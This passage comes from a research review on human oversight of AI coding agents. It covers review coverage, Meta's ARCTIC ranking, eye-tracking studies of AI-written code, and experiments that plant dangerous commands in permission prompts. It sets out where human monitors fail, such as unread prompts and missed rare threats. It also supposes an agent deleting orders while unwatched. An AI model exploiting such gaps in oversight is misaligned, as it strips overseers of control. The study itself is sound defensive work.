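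The whole diff is a more practical choice, since the changed lines are the ones that can break something. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), a study of how file order affects code review, recommends tools that show which files a reviewer has inspected and warn when attention is concentrated in a few of them. But this kind of coverage counts every line equally, and most lines in a large change are routine.

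It also leaves out code outside the diff, and a reviewer can view every changed line without opening the function that makes one of them dangerous. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, found that reviewers of Google's Chromium OS were more likely to catch vulnerabilities they could recognise from a few surrounding lines than those that depended on larger stretches of code or showed up only when the program ran.

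For actions, the counterpart of the road ahead would be the few decisions with serious consequences. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) asks which decisions in a long run warrant a person's verification. A simple answer is to start with actions that are hard to undo or that reach outside the project, such as deleting data, sending messages or changing access rights. Teams could list these actions before the agent starts, so that it's harder to adjust the measure later to suit the result.

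### ARCTIC's attempt to rank the risky code

Meta has built a system, ARCTIC, that tries to identify automatically which regions of a diff most need human scrutiny. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ARCTIC infers what the developer wanted, estimates how far the agent's code departs from it, and ranks the regions. The ranking component, Spotlight, uses a language model in two passes. The first proposes regions with possible problems, giving priority to correctness, security and performance. The second tests each proposal against five criteria, such as whether the claim about the code is correct and whether a senior engineer would accept the comment. Spotlight drops any proposal that fails a criterion, sorts the rest by severity and shows the top few.

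Maddila and colleagues compared Spotlight with Meta's existing AI reviewer on 298 real diffs that engineers had written with AI assistants. In 208 of them, a human reviewer had raised at least one issue that needed action and was visible from the diff alone. The other 90 were clean versions of diffs whose earlier problems the engineers had resolved.

| Measure | Spotlight | Existing AI reviewer |
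|---|---|---|
| Correct on whether the diff needed a comment, 208 problematic diffs | 58.2% | 23.9% |
| Correct on whether the diff needed a comment, all 298 diffs | 59.4% | 45.4% |
| One of its top five findings was at the site of a real defect, problematic diffs | 9.8% | 3.0% |
| Its findings that matched a known issue, problematic diffs | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Known issues that it found, problematic diffs | 9.7% | 3.3% |

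Across all 298 diffs, Spotlight did 1.3 times as well at judging whether a diff needed a comment. Maddila and colleagues' headline figure of 2.4 times covers only the problematic diffs.

If the score for all diffs is a simple average, Spotlight wrongly flagged about 38% of the clean diffs and the existing reviewer about 5%. Spotlight flagged 58% of the problematic diffs, about 20 percentage points more than its rate for clean ones. The existing reviewer flagged 24%, a difference of about 19 points. Most of Spotlight's advantage on this measure therefore seems to come from flagging more diffs of both kinds. A 38% false-flag rate would be hard to reconcile with Maddila and colleagues' statement that both systems handle clean diffs well.

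Spotlight was better at finding the right place, but still missed it in about nine out of ten problematic diffs. A reviewer who looked only at its top five regions would usually not have looked at the issue that a colleague had raised. It would be unwise to treat these regions as the equivalent of the road ahead when scoring reviewers' attention.

Maddila and colleagues also asked whether Spotlight's regions match real review activity. In their benchmark, they compared the regions with written comments and found a poor match. They did not compare them with gaze, scrolling or dwell time. A reviewer may study fifty lines closely and write nothing because the code is fine, so Spotlight's regions could be a better match for where people look than for where they comment. Spotlight may also have found real faults that no reviewer noticed, which would count as errors in the benchmark.

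Meta then let some engineers review their own agent-written changes and merge them before a colleague had reviewed them, if ARCTIC's signals looked good. Maddila and colleagues report that nobody has traced a defect to these changes, but engineers later reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Rates this low can differ because of a handful of reverts. Still, changes that had passed ARCTIC's checks ought to have been safer than average, so the result is not reassuring. We also can't tell from the rollout whether Spotlight improved anyone's attention, because the reported results don't include where the engineers looked.

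### A worked session

Suppose the developer with the web shop asks the agent to move all the shop's email to the background queue and lets it work in auto mode. All the numbers here are invented. She watches its first 19 actions and then goes to a meeting. The agent takes 31 more actions in the 22 minutes she is away. When she returns, she opens the results of six of those 31.

She then reviews the diff and views 180 of its 300 changed lines, with a total dwell time of 240 seconds. She spends 150 of those seconds on the 60 lines that a ranking tool has marked as high-risk, and views all of them. She merges the change, which goes live immediately. One of the 120 lines she didn't view makes the queue discard any message that fails to send, so some customers never receive their password resets. The agent wrote that line while she was away, in one of the actions whose results she didn't open.

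| Measure | Calculation | Result | Would it have flagged the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest unobserved interval | Read from the log | 22 minutes, 31 actions | Partly. It shows that the agent worked unwatched for a long time, but not where the fault is |
| Share of actions never viewed | (31 − 6) ÷ 50 | 50% | Partly. The edit with the fault is one of 25 on the list |
| Coverage of changed lines | 180 ÷ 300 | 60% | Yes. The fault is in the 120 lines that it identifies as unviewed |
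| Dwell time per viewed line | 240 ÷ 180 | 1.3 seconds | Not without a standard to compare it with |
| Share of review time on high-risk regions | 150 ÷ 240 | 62.5% | No. The review looks well directed |
| Faulty line viewed before it took effect | No view before the merge | No | Yes, but only after someone has found the fault |

Coverage does best, but partly because the example places the fault in the unviewed lines. If the fault were equally likely to be on any line, there would be a 40% chance that it was in the unviewed ones. In the other 60% of cases, the coverage warning would direct her to the wrong lines. Still, reading the remaining 120 lines would take only another 160 seconds at her reading speed.

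She covered 180 lines in four minutes, or 2,700 an hour. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) uses 200 lines an hour as an acceptable review rate, at which the whole diff would take an hour and a half. Her review was far too fast by that standard, but almost every quick review of an agent's work would also fail it, including reviews of changes with nothing wrong in them.

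The share of time on high-risk regions would have been misleading. She followed the ranking tool's suggestions and got a good score, but the fault was somewhere the tool hadn't marked. The measure could realistically fail this way, because Spotlight's top regions rarely matched a known issue.

Now suppose the fault was a command instead of a line of code. Ten minutes into her meeting, the agent clears the live queue and deletes pending orders. If she opens that result when she returns, the share of actions never viewed falls from 50% to 48%, so the session looks slightly better even though the orders are gone. The timing measure still shows that she looked too late, because her first look came after the command took effect. A tool can't calculate that measure during the session, since nobody knows yet which action is faulty. But it could check whether she has viewed each hard-to-undo action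 before the agent carries it out, which in practice means stopping to ask her.

### The study needed to link the measures to harm

Glance measures became useful in driving because researchers compared crashes with ordinary driving. The equivalent for agent review would be a case-control study, in which researchers start from a known outcome and look for differences in what came before it.

In a study of human code review, Paul and colleagues compared 516 Chromium OS reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. They found the missed defects by tracing later security fixes back to the changes that introduced the faults. For each fix, they looked up which earlier change had last modified the lines it altered, or the lines around any code it inserted, and checked the results by hand. The same method would work for an agent's code. For harmful commands, researchers could start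 from incident reports and search the agent's log.

Paul and colleagues had no record of where reviewers looked, and nobody can reconstruct one afterwards. A study of agents would have to record where every volunteer looks before anyone knows which sessions will go wrong. The naturalistic driving studies filmed their volunteers for the same reason. Researchers in the agent study could then analyse only the harmful sessions and a sample of the rest.

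Every change in Paul and colleagues' data contained a security defect, so the comparison shows how reviews that caught the defect differed from reviews that missed it. To learn whether poor attention raises the overall risk of harm, researchers would also need sessions that ended well. As with the matched clips in the driving studies, these should come from the same people and have similar tasks, diff sizes and permission settings.

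A harmless session contains no faulty line, so the timing measure can't be compared directly between harmful and harmless sessions. One solution is to test whether reviewers were less likely to have viewed the line that caused the harm than similar lines nearby in the same diff. The same person reviewed all of these lines, so their general carefulness can't explain a difference.

The study should also report how many of the missed faults were in lines the reviewer had viewed. If 70 of 100 missed faults were in viewed lines, making people look at every line could prevent at most 30 of the misses. That figure would show how much attention measures can contribute, and you can calculate it without a comparison group.

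Paul and colleagues found that reviews that took longer were more likely to have caught the defect. But finding a defect leads to discussion and repairs, which make a review longer, so researchers should count only viewing that happens before the reviewer first raises the problem, or before the change takes effect. The people who calculate the measures shouldn't know which sessions ended in harm.

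The main obstacle is the number of sessions the researchers would need to record. Suppose 20% of harmless sessions have low coverage, and low coverage doubles the odds of harm. With four harmless sessions for each harmful one, the researchers would need about 100 harmful sessions for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If they counted reverts as harm, and reverts were as rare as the 0.17% that Maddila and colleagues report for ordinary changes, they would have to record about 60,000 sessions to find 100 harmful ones.

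Few organisations could put eye trackers on that many reviews. A large company could record what was on the screen in every review and track gaze in a smaller group, then use that group to estimate how often an item on the screen went unseen. It could also count near misses, such as faults that a second reviewer or a late test caught just before release. Near misses would be more common than faults that reach release, but in the driving data looking away was much more strongly linked to crashes than to near-crashes, so researchers should report the two outcomes separately.

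Even a study of that size would leave some doubt about cause, because reviewers probably look longest at changes that seem dangerous, just as drivers look away when the road seems safe. Riskier code would then get more careful viewing, and the study would underestimate how much careful viewing helps.

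## Eye-tracking experiments on reviewing AI-written code

Eye-tracking experiments on AI-written code are too small to connect gaze with real harm. Most have between 15 and 53 participants, who spend an hour or two in a laboratory. But they can show whether people look at the code at all, whether they look longer when they think a model wrote it, and whether looking longer helps them find faults. Some researchers found that AI-written code gets less attention than other code and others found that it gets more, partly because their participants did different tasks.

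### Suggestions that nobody looks at

Tools such as GitHub Copilot suggest code in the editor while a developer types. The developer can accept a suggestion with a keystroke or keep typing. In *An Eye for AI*, Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026) tracked the gaze of 35 professional and student developers as they programmed with these suggestions. The researchers also logged every suggestion and edit, so they could match what the developers looked at with what the developers did next.

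People never looked at about half of the suggestions. They looked at the others for about 0.9 seconds on average and left more than three-quarters of those unused. If they used only suggestions they had looked at, they used at most about 12 out of every 100.

A 0.9-second look allows perhaps two or three fixations. That may be enough to judge the end of a line the developer was already typing, but it isn't enough to read a new function.

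Developers can only rubber-stamp suggestions they accept, because ignored suggestions never become part of the code. To measure rubber-stamping, researchers would need to know how long developers looked at the suggestions they accepted. The 0.9-second average combines accepted and rejected suggestions. The study's *Replication Package* (2026), which contains the data and scripts behind the results, might allow someone to calculate the average for accepted suggestions alone.

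Suggestions appear and disappear as the developer types, so a gaze position is useless unless the researcher knows what was on that part of the screen at that moment. The same researchers built *PosEyeDOM*, a tool that logs where Copilot's suggestions appear and synchronises the log with an eye tracker. A study of permission prompts would need a similar log.

### The same code with and without an AI label

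Khojah and colleagues studied how people review finished code. Their 32 participants came from 20 software organisations and averaged seven years of experience. Each reviewed four Python files as pull requests, with up to ten minutes per file. The code came from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and Copilot, so people had written all of it. The researchers labelled one or two segments in some of the files as the work of CodeForgeAI, a fictitious tool.

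The researchers used a crossover design in which each participant reviewed four different files, two with labels and two without. The researchers assigned four people to each of eight orders, so 16 people saw each segment with its label and the other 16 saw it without.

To see why this helps, suppose that file X takes everyone ten seconds longer to read than file Y, and that a label adds five seconds to either file. These numbers are invented:

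| | Labelled file | Unlabelled file | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | X, 30 s | Y, 15 s | +15 s |
| Ben | Y, 20 s | X, 25 s | −5 s |

Each person's difference includes the gap between the files as well as the effect of the label, so neither is right on its own. Their average is five seconds, which is the true effect of the label. The researchers' statistical model also adjusts for each person's usual reading time, the order of the files and any lasting effect of having just seen labelled code. Neither the order nor the earlier labels had a clear effect.

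The model assumes total fixation time on a segment follows a gamma distribution, which suits quantities that are always positive and occasionally very large. Its mean is α/β. The label adds a coefficient, γ, to the logarithm of α, so it multiplies the mean by e^γ. Khojah and colleagues estimated γ at 0.33 (95% credible interval 0.09 to 0.56), or about 39% more looking time (9% to 75%). The model allows the effect to differ between segments, so 39% isn't an average for all code.

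In one six-line segment, the label added about 5 seconds to the typical 15 seconds. In a more complex 25-line segment, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. It added hardly any time to segments that people could read quickly. The 60% figure is the largest of seven uncertain estimates, so the true effect on that segment is probably somewhat smaller.

It is also unclear how much of the extra time came from believing that a model had written the code, because the label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code and the editor highlighted the whole segment. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review, and some looked back and forth between it and the code to check that the two matched. A label that only named the tool might have had a smaller effect.

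### Does saccade length measure thoroughness?

The label had almost no effect on saccade length (estimated coefficient 0.01, 95% credible interval −0.07 to 0.10). Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on labelled code but reviewed it no more thoroughly. This conclusion depends on their assumption that short saccades indicate a thorough review.

The assumption comes mainly from research on ordinary reading, where people's eyes make shorter jumps (saccades) when a text is difficult. Saccade length doesn't correlate with fixation time, so it could provide information that fixation time doesn't.

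*Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs* (Smith, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for it in code too. People who located a bug had shorter average distances between fixations than people who failed. But someone who already suspects a line will keep looking around it, so the short distances may result from finding the bug.

Saccade length can also fail to reveal that a reviewer skipped part of the code. If a reviewer reads the first half of a 20-line function line by line and never looks at the second half, the saccades inside the function are all short, so the review looks thorough. Khojah and colleagues measured saccades within each segment, so their average could not reveal this kind of skipping.

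In 2020, Bertram and colleagues asked people to review patches that automatic repair tools had written, but labelled some of the patches as human work. According to Khojah and colleagues, reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they thought a machine had written a patch. Average saccade length stayed at around 100 pixels whatever the label, so it didn't reflect this change in how people reviewed.

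Longer saccades may also reflect skill rather than less thorough reading. *From Tokens to Structure* (Su, Brasser and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which expert programmers made longer saccades than novices, apparently because they processed the code more efficiently.

In the label experiment, people seem to have looked longer at labelled code without changing the size of their eye movements. It is still unknown whether they examined it more thoroughly. Coverage and return visits would measure that more directly.

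### Urgent patches and senior authors

A label can also change how long people look at code without clearly improving their judgement. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) gave 37 students six patches for JFreeChart, a Java charting library with about 300,000 lines of code. The students had up to ten minutes for each patch and could look through the rest of the project. Each patch came with a bug report that labelled the patch high or low priority and described its author as either a senior developer who charged $100 an hour or a junior one who charged $40. The researchers varied these labels while keeping the code the same.

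| Measure | High priority | Low priority | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the review | 449 s | 406 s | 0.04 |
| Total fixation time | 271 s | 236 s | 0.03 |
| Correct answers | 70% | 63% | 0.3 |
| Patches accepted | 56% | 50% | 0.5 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the label had no effect. Students looked at high-priority patches for about 15% longer, but the improvement in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

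The extra time may still have helped. Assuming the 222 reviews were independent and split evenly between the two priorities, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from about 5 percentage points worse to 19 points better. A ten-point gain would matter a lot in practice, and an experiment of this size could easily miss it.

The students also concentrated more on the relevant tests when a patch was high priority, and more on the relevant methods when it was low priority. They rated the overall quality of high-priority patches higher, although the code was the same. The author's seniority changed how students divided their attention, but it didn't significantly change total looking time, accuracy or acceptance.

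An agent's interface could easily label a change as urgent or risky. These results suggest that even if people look at labelled changes for longer, that doesn't prove the labels work, and a team would also need to check whether people catch more faults.

### Earlier studies of Copilot

Al Madi (2022) found in *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* that people paid less attention to code when they wrote it with Copilot. He asked 21 students to program a text version of the game Minesweeper in Python. Each student worked for 20 minutes with Copilot and 20 minutes with a human partner. With the partner, they typed for 10 minutes and watched the partner type for the other 10. Fifteen students produced usable gaze recordings.

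Students looked at each token (a single word or symbol in the code) for an average of 585 milliseconds when they worked with Copilot, 696 when they typed beside a human partner, and 664 when they watched the partner type. Al Madi saw some students accept Copilot's suggestions with little or no inspection, and he suggests that some relied too heavily on the tool.

But the students also produced more code with Copilot. Adjusted for time, they produced 19 logical lines, compared with 11 when they typed beside a partner and 15 when they watched. With more code to read in the same time, people spend less time looking at each token, even if they concentrate just as hard. The study also compared whole sessions, so the Copilot figure includes code that students typed themselves. Less gaze per token therefore doesn't necessarily mean the students trusted Copilot's code too much.

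Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether knowing that an AI wrote the code affects how developers validate and repair it. They had Copilot generate code with 12 known bugs across three small Java projects, then gave 28 participants, mostly students, 20 minutes per project to find and repair the bugs. They told 14 participants that Copilot had written the code. They told the other 14 nothing about its origin, and 11 of this group said afterwards that they hadn't realised Copilot had written it.

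The informed group fixed 58% of the bugs and the other group 45%, which works out to 97 and 75 bugs out of 168 per group. The informed group also had 23% more fixation time, though that difference was right at the usual significance threshold (p = 0.050).

Most of the other differences were weaker. Informed participants used search and navigation features more and spent more time in saccades, which Tang and colleagues interpret as greater search effort. Both results meet only a looser 10% significance threshold. At that threshold, about one in ten comparisons would look positive by chance, and the researchers made many.

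They also conclude that informed participants paid more attention to the prompts, which appeared as comments in the code. However, the reported ratio of time on code to time on comments was higher in the informed group (0.233 compared with 0.179), which contradicts that conclusion. It would also mean that people spent about five times as long on comments as on code. The ratio is probably inverted, in which case the numbers fit the conclusion.

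### More attention or less?

These experiments appear to disagree about whether AI-written code gets more attention, but they compared different things.

| Study | What people did | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alakmeh and colleagues | Wrote code while suggestions appeared | None with human-written code | About half of suggestions never viewed |
| Al Madi | Wrote a game | Copilot or a human partner | 12% to 16% less gaze per token with Copilot |
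| Khojah and colleagues | Reviewed finished files | Same code with or without an AI label | More gaze on labelled segments |
| Tang and colleagues | Found and repaired bugs | Same code, with or without being told its origin | 23% more fixation time when told |
| Bertram and colleagues | Reviewed patches | Machine or human label | Gaze moved from code to tests |

A suggestion interrupts someone who is writing code, and they can ignore it without consequence. A reviewer has no other task, and those in the experiments had explicit instructions to examine the code. These differences plausibly explain why people skip suggestions while writing code but read segments carefully while reviewing it.

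The label experiments tested what people do when they are told about the code's origin, and didn't compare AI-written code with human-written code. Khojah and colleagues used only human-written code, and Tang and colleagues used code from Copilot for both groups. A developer who runs a coding agent knows where the code came from and may review only AI-written code all day. The extra attention that a label attracted in a one-hour session might fade once every change carries the same label.

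The choice of measure can reverse the result. Suppose a developer spends 35 seconds looking at 50 tokens of her own code and 58 seconds looking at 100 tokens from an agent. Her total looking time rises by 66%, but her time per token falls from 700 to 580 milliseconds. Al Madi would record this as less attention, while someone measuring total fixation time would record it as more. For agent review, time per token is the more worrying figure, because agents can increase the amount of code without increasing the time people have to read it.

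Attention to a single tool also varies with the task. Fraser, Deng and Thai (2025), in *How customization supports developer engagement*, tracked student developers who had an AI chat window in their editor. The students gave the chat less than 1% of their visual attention when interpreting a cryptic function, but nearly 19% when doing mechanical work such as installing packages. They mostly ignored the tool when they wanted to understand the code themselves. Neither figure describes how much attention people pay to AI in general.

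### Looking at a fault and finding it

Gaze measures would be most useful if they could predict which faults a reviewer will catch. Early research focused on scan time, the time a reviewer spends on a first pass through the code before studying particular parts. In 2006, Uwano and colleagues found that reviewers who scanned too briefly tended to take longer to find the defect. Sharif, Falcone and Maletic partly replicated the experiment in 2012 with a larger group and again found that scanning was related to how quickly reviewers found defects.

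Those results are more about how quickly reviewers find a fault than whether they find it. A reviewer who skips the first pass may still find the fault eventually if the experiment allows enough time. People reviewing an agent's work usually decide for themselves when to stop, so a slow reviewer could easily stop before finding the fault. Short programs are also easy to scan from beginning to end, which isn't practical for a change that covers thirty files.

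Time spent looking at the faulty code itself seems a more promising measure. Khojah and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Chandrika and colleagues, who found that people who looked longer at buggy code also found more bugs. But they may have looked longer because they had already spotted the bug, since people keep looking at something odd once they notice it.

The experiment by Smith and colleagues is especially useful because it includes many failed searches. They gave 21 programmers, 20 of them students, real bug reports from three C programs, the largest with about 1.4 million lines. The programmers had up to 30 minutes per bug to find the line responsible just by reading the code. In all eight bugs, the program failed to release memory, released it twice or wrote past the end of it. The researchers graded each answer from 1 to 5, with 0 for no answer.

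Only about 18% of the answers gave the exact location of the fault. Programmers who failed had often looked at the faulty line without recognising the fault. Those who succeeded returned to the line, spent longer on it, or both. They also reread more of the code in general.

A reviewer can look at a faulty line and see nothing wrong with it. In one of the bugs, the line `free(seat_device);` releases the memory for an input device, which is normally good practice. But the device held the only link to a second block of memory, which the program should have released first. A reviewer has to know about the second block to see the problem, but a coverage measure would count the line as viewed whether or not they knew.

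The total amount of looking was also a poor guide to how well people did on each bug:

| Bug's code name | Mean fixations on code | Mean time | Mean location score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 460 | 645 s | 4.78 |
| Weevil | 1,062 | 933 s | 3.44 |
| Ladybug | 773 | 1,330 s | 3.20 |
| Hornet | 1,250 | 1,536 s | 3.13 |
| Stonefly | 1,024 | 1,426 s | 2.67 |
| Mantis | 658 | 1,159 s | 2.22 |
| Silverfish | 588 | 1,241 s | 1.86 |
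| Firefly | 890 | 1,259 s | 1.71 |

Across these eight bugs, fixations have almost no correlation with location score (about −0.1). The correlation between time and location score is about −0.6, because people took longer over bugs they found hard. You therefore can't compare looking times across different changes without accounting for how difficult they are, though looking longer at a particular bug may still help.

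Return visits may therefore be a better sign of a careful review than coverage or total time. Researchers still need to test this measure on harmless code, because people presumably also return to lines that are merely confusing. They could also compare how long people who found the fault and people who missed it looked at the faulty line on their first visit, before most of them had recognised the problem. If both groups looked equally long at first, the later difference in looking time would mostly result from finding the fault.

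These programmers also knew that a bug existed and had a description of its symptoms. People reviewing an agent's work usually have neither advantage, so an even higher proportion of them could look at a faulty line without recognising the fault.

Other physical measurements might help distinguish looking at code from understanding it. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity and skin conductance as well as gaze while people programmed with AI at two universities. The brain and skin sensors are even less practical for everyday work than an eye tracker, but they could help researchers interpret long looks.

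### Small files and imprecise trackers

Most eye-tracking experiments use very little code. According to Vanderbilt University's *Programmer visual attention during context aware code summarization* (2025), most earlier studies were limited to one function or method at a time. In that study, ten experienced programmers each summarised 40 pieces of code from five large projects. Khojah and colleagues removed dependencies between files so that people could finish in ten minutes, and provided no tests. A reviewer can read a whole 77-line file in that time, so their experiment couldn't show what people skip when an agent changes two thousand lines.

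The trackers are also less exact than a gaze heatmap suggests. Al Madi dropped recordings with an error of more than 1.5 degrees. At 65 centimetres from the screen, that is about 1.7 centimetres, or roughly three lines of code in an ordinary editor. Even half a degree is about one line, which is another reason to measure coverage by function instead of by line.

Researchers can reduce the error with larger text and frequent calibration. Tang and colleagues set the text to 20 points and recalibrated before each task. Su and colleagues used a chin and forehead rest. With the rest, their tracker's average error can be as low as 0.15 degrees in ideal conditions. That is accurate enough to distinguish lines of code, but a head rest is impractical for developers who review pull requests all day.

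Studies are also hard to compare because Khojah and colleagues counted a pause as a fixation only if it lasted at least 200 milliseconds, while Smith and colleagues used a minimum of 80. A reader who pauses for 150 milliseconds on each of ten words makes ten fixations under the 80-millisecond minimum and none under the 200-millisecond one. Excluding short pauses also changes the distances between fixations, so saccade lengths from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

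Many participants were students, which could affect the results. They also knew that a camera was tracking their eyes, and people probably read more carefully when they know this. The laboratory figures may therefore overstate how closely developers review code at their desks.

None of the experiments on suggestions, labelled files or patches tracked people while they supervised an autonomous agent. An agent's code can also appear gradually as the person watches. Su and colleagues showed 53 people three short Java programs and found that people made fewer but longer fixations when the code appeared piece by piece than when it appeared all at once. They displayed a token every 200 to 340 milliseconds so that people could keep up. At the speed they cite for GPT-5 models, about 99 tokens a second, the code would have appeared 20 to 34 times faster. Nobody could read every token at that rate,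 so gaze data from live output would mostly show which parts people sampled.

Permission prompts should be easier to study because they are short, don't move and stay on screen until the person answers. If a researcher placed the command several centimetres from the approve button, even a tracker with a one-degree error could show which one the person looked at.

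## Experiments that plant a dangerous command

Planted items can show whether a reviewer noticed a danger, which gaze alone can't. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked people's gaze and recorded whether they fixed faults planted in code. People fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks, and they made fewer fixations per minute in those tasks than in the ones where they failed (147 compared with 167). But the 16 people who fixed one fault and missed another made about seven more fixations per minute when they succeeded. Confidence was no better as a guide. In 34 of the 43 failed tasks, people rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative, but in five tasks people ran a test that exposed the fault and didn't recognise what the result meant.

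### One dangerous prompt per tester

The largest experiment of this kind on permission prompts is Anthropic's August 2026 test. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study, and each saw one swapped prompt partway through the session. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Only 143 testers blocked the command, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 15.8%). If the true rate were 11.6%, there would be a 2.5% chance of 143 or more catches, and if it were 15.8%, there would be a 2.5% chance of 143 or fewer. The interval doesn't account for the choice of commands. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, and a different set could have produced a very different rate. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

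Anthropic also ran its auto mode classifier on the same commands. It published the totals and the number of cases where only one of the two blocked the command, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers blocked 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so adding one tester as a second check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

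Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic doesn't give the size of either group. If three of 60 testers blocked the command in the later group, the 95% confidence interval would run from 1% to 14%. The decline may reflect fatigue, but someone who has just seen 50 harmless prompts also has good reason to expect another. It is also unclear whether the planted prompt appeared at a random point. If it appeared at a fixed time, people who clicked quickly would have seen more prompts by then, and they may have been less careful from the start.

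Anthropic also doesn't report how long testers took to approve the command. Those times could have shown how many of the 910 who approved it did so too fast to have read it.

The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had little to lose. That probably made them less careful, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have had the opposite effect. It is also unclear how many would have recognised the danger if they had read the command attentively. They are called professional testers in Anthropic's text but developers in a chart caption that Willison reproduces.

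A comparison condition would have helped distinguish people who overlook a problem while supervising from people who would have missed it anyway. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) included one. Its participants did eight web tasks alone and watched an agent do eight others, without knowing that the study was about manipulative web pages.

Anthropic published its result in the announcement that auto mode would become the default. The company therefore had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. Nobody appears to have repeated the test independently.

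### Why a catch rate needs a false alarm rate

Suppose four reviewers each answer 1,000 permission prompts, of which ten are dangerous. These numbers are invented:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies everything | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Denies one in ten at random | 10% | 10% | 89.2% |
| Reads the prompts, blocks 6 dangerous and 10 harmless ones | 60% | 1% | 98.6% |

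The share of correct decisions is no better than the catch rate alone for measuring how closely people review commands, because the reviewer who approves everything scores higher than the one who reads. Identifying the reviewer who reads requires both the catch rate and the rate of blocking harmless commands. That reviewer is 60 times as likely to block a dangerous command as a harmless one.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers blocked harmless prompts, so the 13.6% block rate for dangerous commands is hard to interpret. If the testers also blocked 13.6% of harmless prompts, they weren't distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they blocked 3% of harmless prompts, about the rate at which Claude Code users reject permission prompts in general, they were four or five times as likely to block a dangerous command as a harmless one.

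According to Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Anthropic reported in a separate analysis that its classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones on production traffic.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports both rates for human reviewers. People without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's requests and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those requests. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and 5.9% of the necessary actions, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

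These people caught far more than Anthropic's testers, but even an attentive person would not always have refused the overreach. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Many of the 30 presumably understood the call and thought it helpful. A planted item measures attention only if almost nobody who understood it would approve it.

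### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

Alex Wauters got a much higher catch rate from a browser game in which people approve or deny a coding agent's commands for 60 seconds. His results, in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, cover more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. That is about ten decisions per play, or one every six seconds. The average player missed about one threat in three, and some kinds of threat were much harder to spot than others:

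| Kind of threat | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system's settings | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the project, such as reading cloud credentials | 35.0% |

Players also blocked many harmless commands. They stopped the agent from downloading packages from a company's internal server 59% of the time, from deleting old build files 45% of the time, and from stopping a program that was occupying a network port 43% of the time. Wauters picked these as examples of over-blocking, so these rates are probably higher than average. He gives no overall false alarm rate.

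Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five harmless commands. Another 7% approved every command. Catching every threat is weak evidence of skill, because a typical game included only three or four. If every player had the same 66% chance of catching each threat, about a quarter would catch them all by luck.

Players missed one command more often than any other, approving it 64.7% of the time. It looked routine in the prompt, but players could have seen that it was suspicious from the agent's history, displayed just above. They missed the three commands of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other threats that would send data out or run outside code.

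Wauters suspects that players didn't read the history closely. They may also have read it without understanding it, since they had only seconds to decide. A researcher who tracked attention to the prompt alone would record some of these players as careful, so an eye-tracking study of prompts should treat the history as a separate area of interest. A real agent's tool output appears in the history, so the evidence that a command is dangerous may be in a result that the reviewer never expanded.

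The game's data are rough. People chose to play it, and scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* mentions a few fake scores, including one from a supposed 465 commands in a minute. Some of the right answers are debatable. For example, 45.9% of the time, players approved a command that reads the developer's shell settings, which is harmless unless the developer keeps secret keys there.

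### Why people miss rare threats

About 34% of the commands in the game were threats. In Anthropic's study, a tester who reached the planted command after 50 harmless prompts had seen one threat in 51 prompts, or about 2%. Players also knew they were looking for threats, and they learned from their errors because the game froze briefly after each one. The testers had no warning and got no signal when they made a mistake.

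The difficulty of the commands probably doesn't explain the gap. Players caught 88% of the obviously destructive threats, which seem closest to Anthropic's "clearly dangerous" commands.

In visual search experiments, people look for a target among similar items, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with simulated baggage in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

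*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that older research on rare signals used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, whereas a medical image stays visible until the expert moves on. A permission prompt also stays on screen, but unlimited time to look doesn't necessarily keep reviewers from missing a rare dangerous command.

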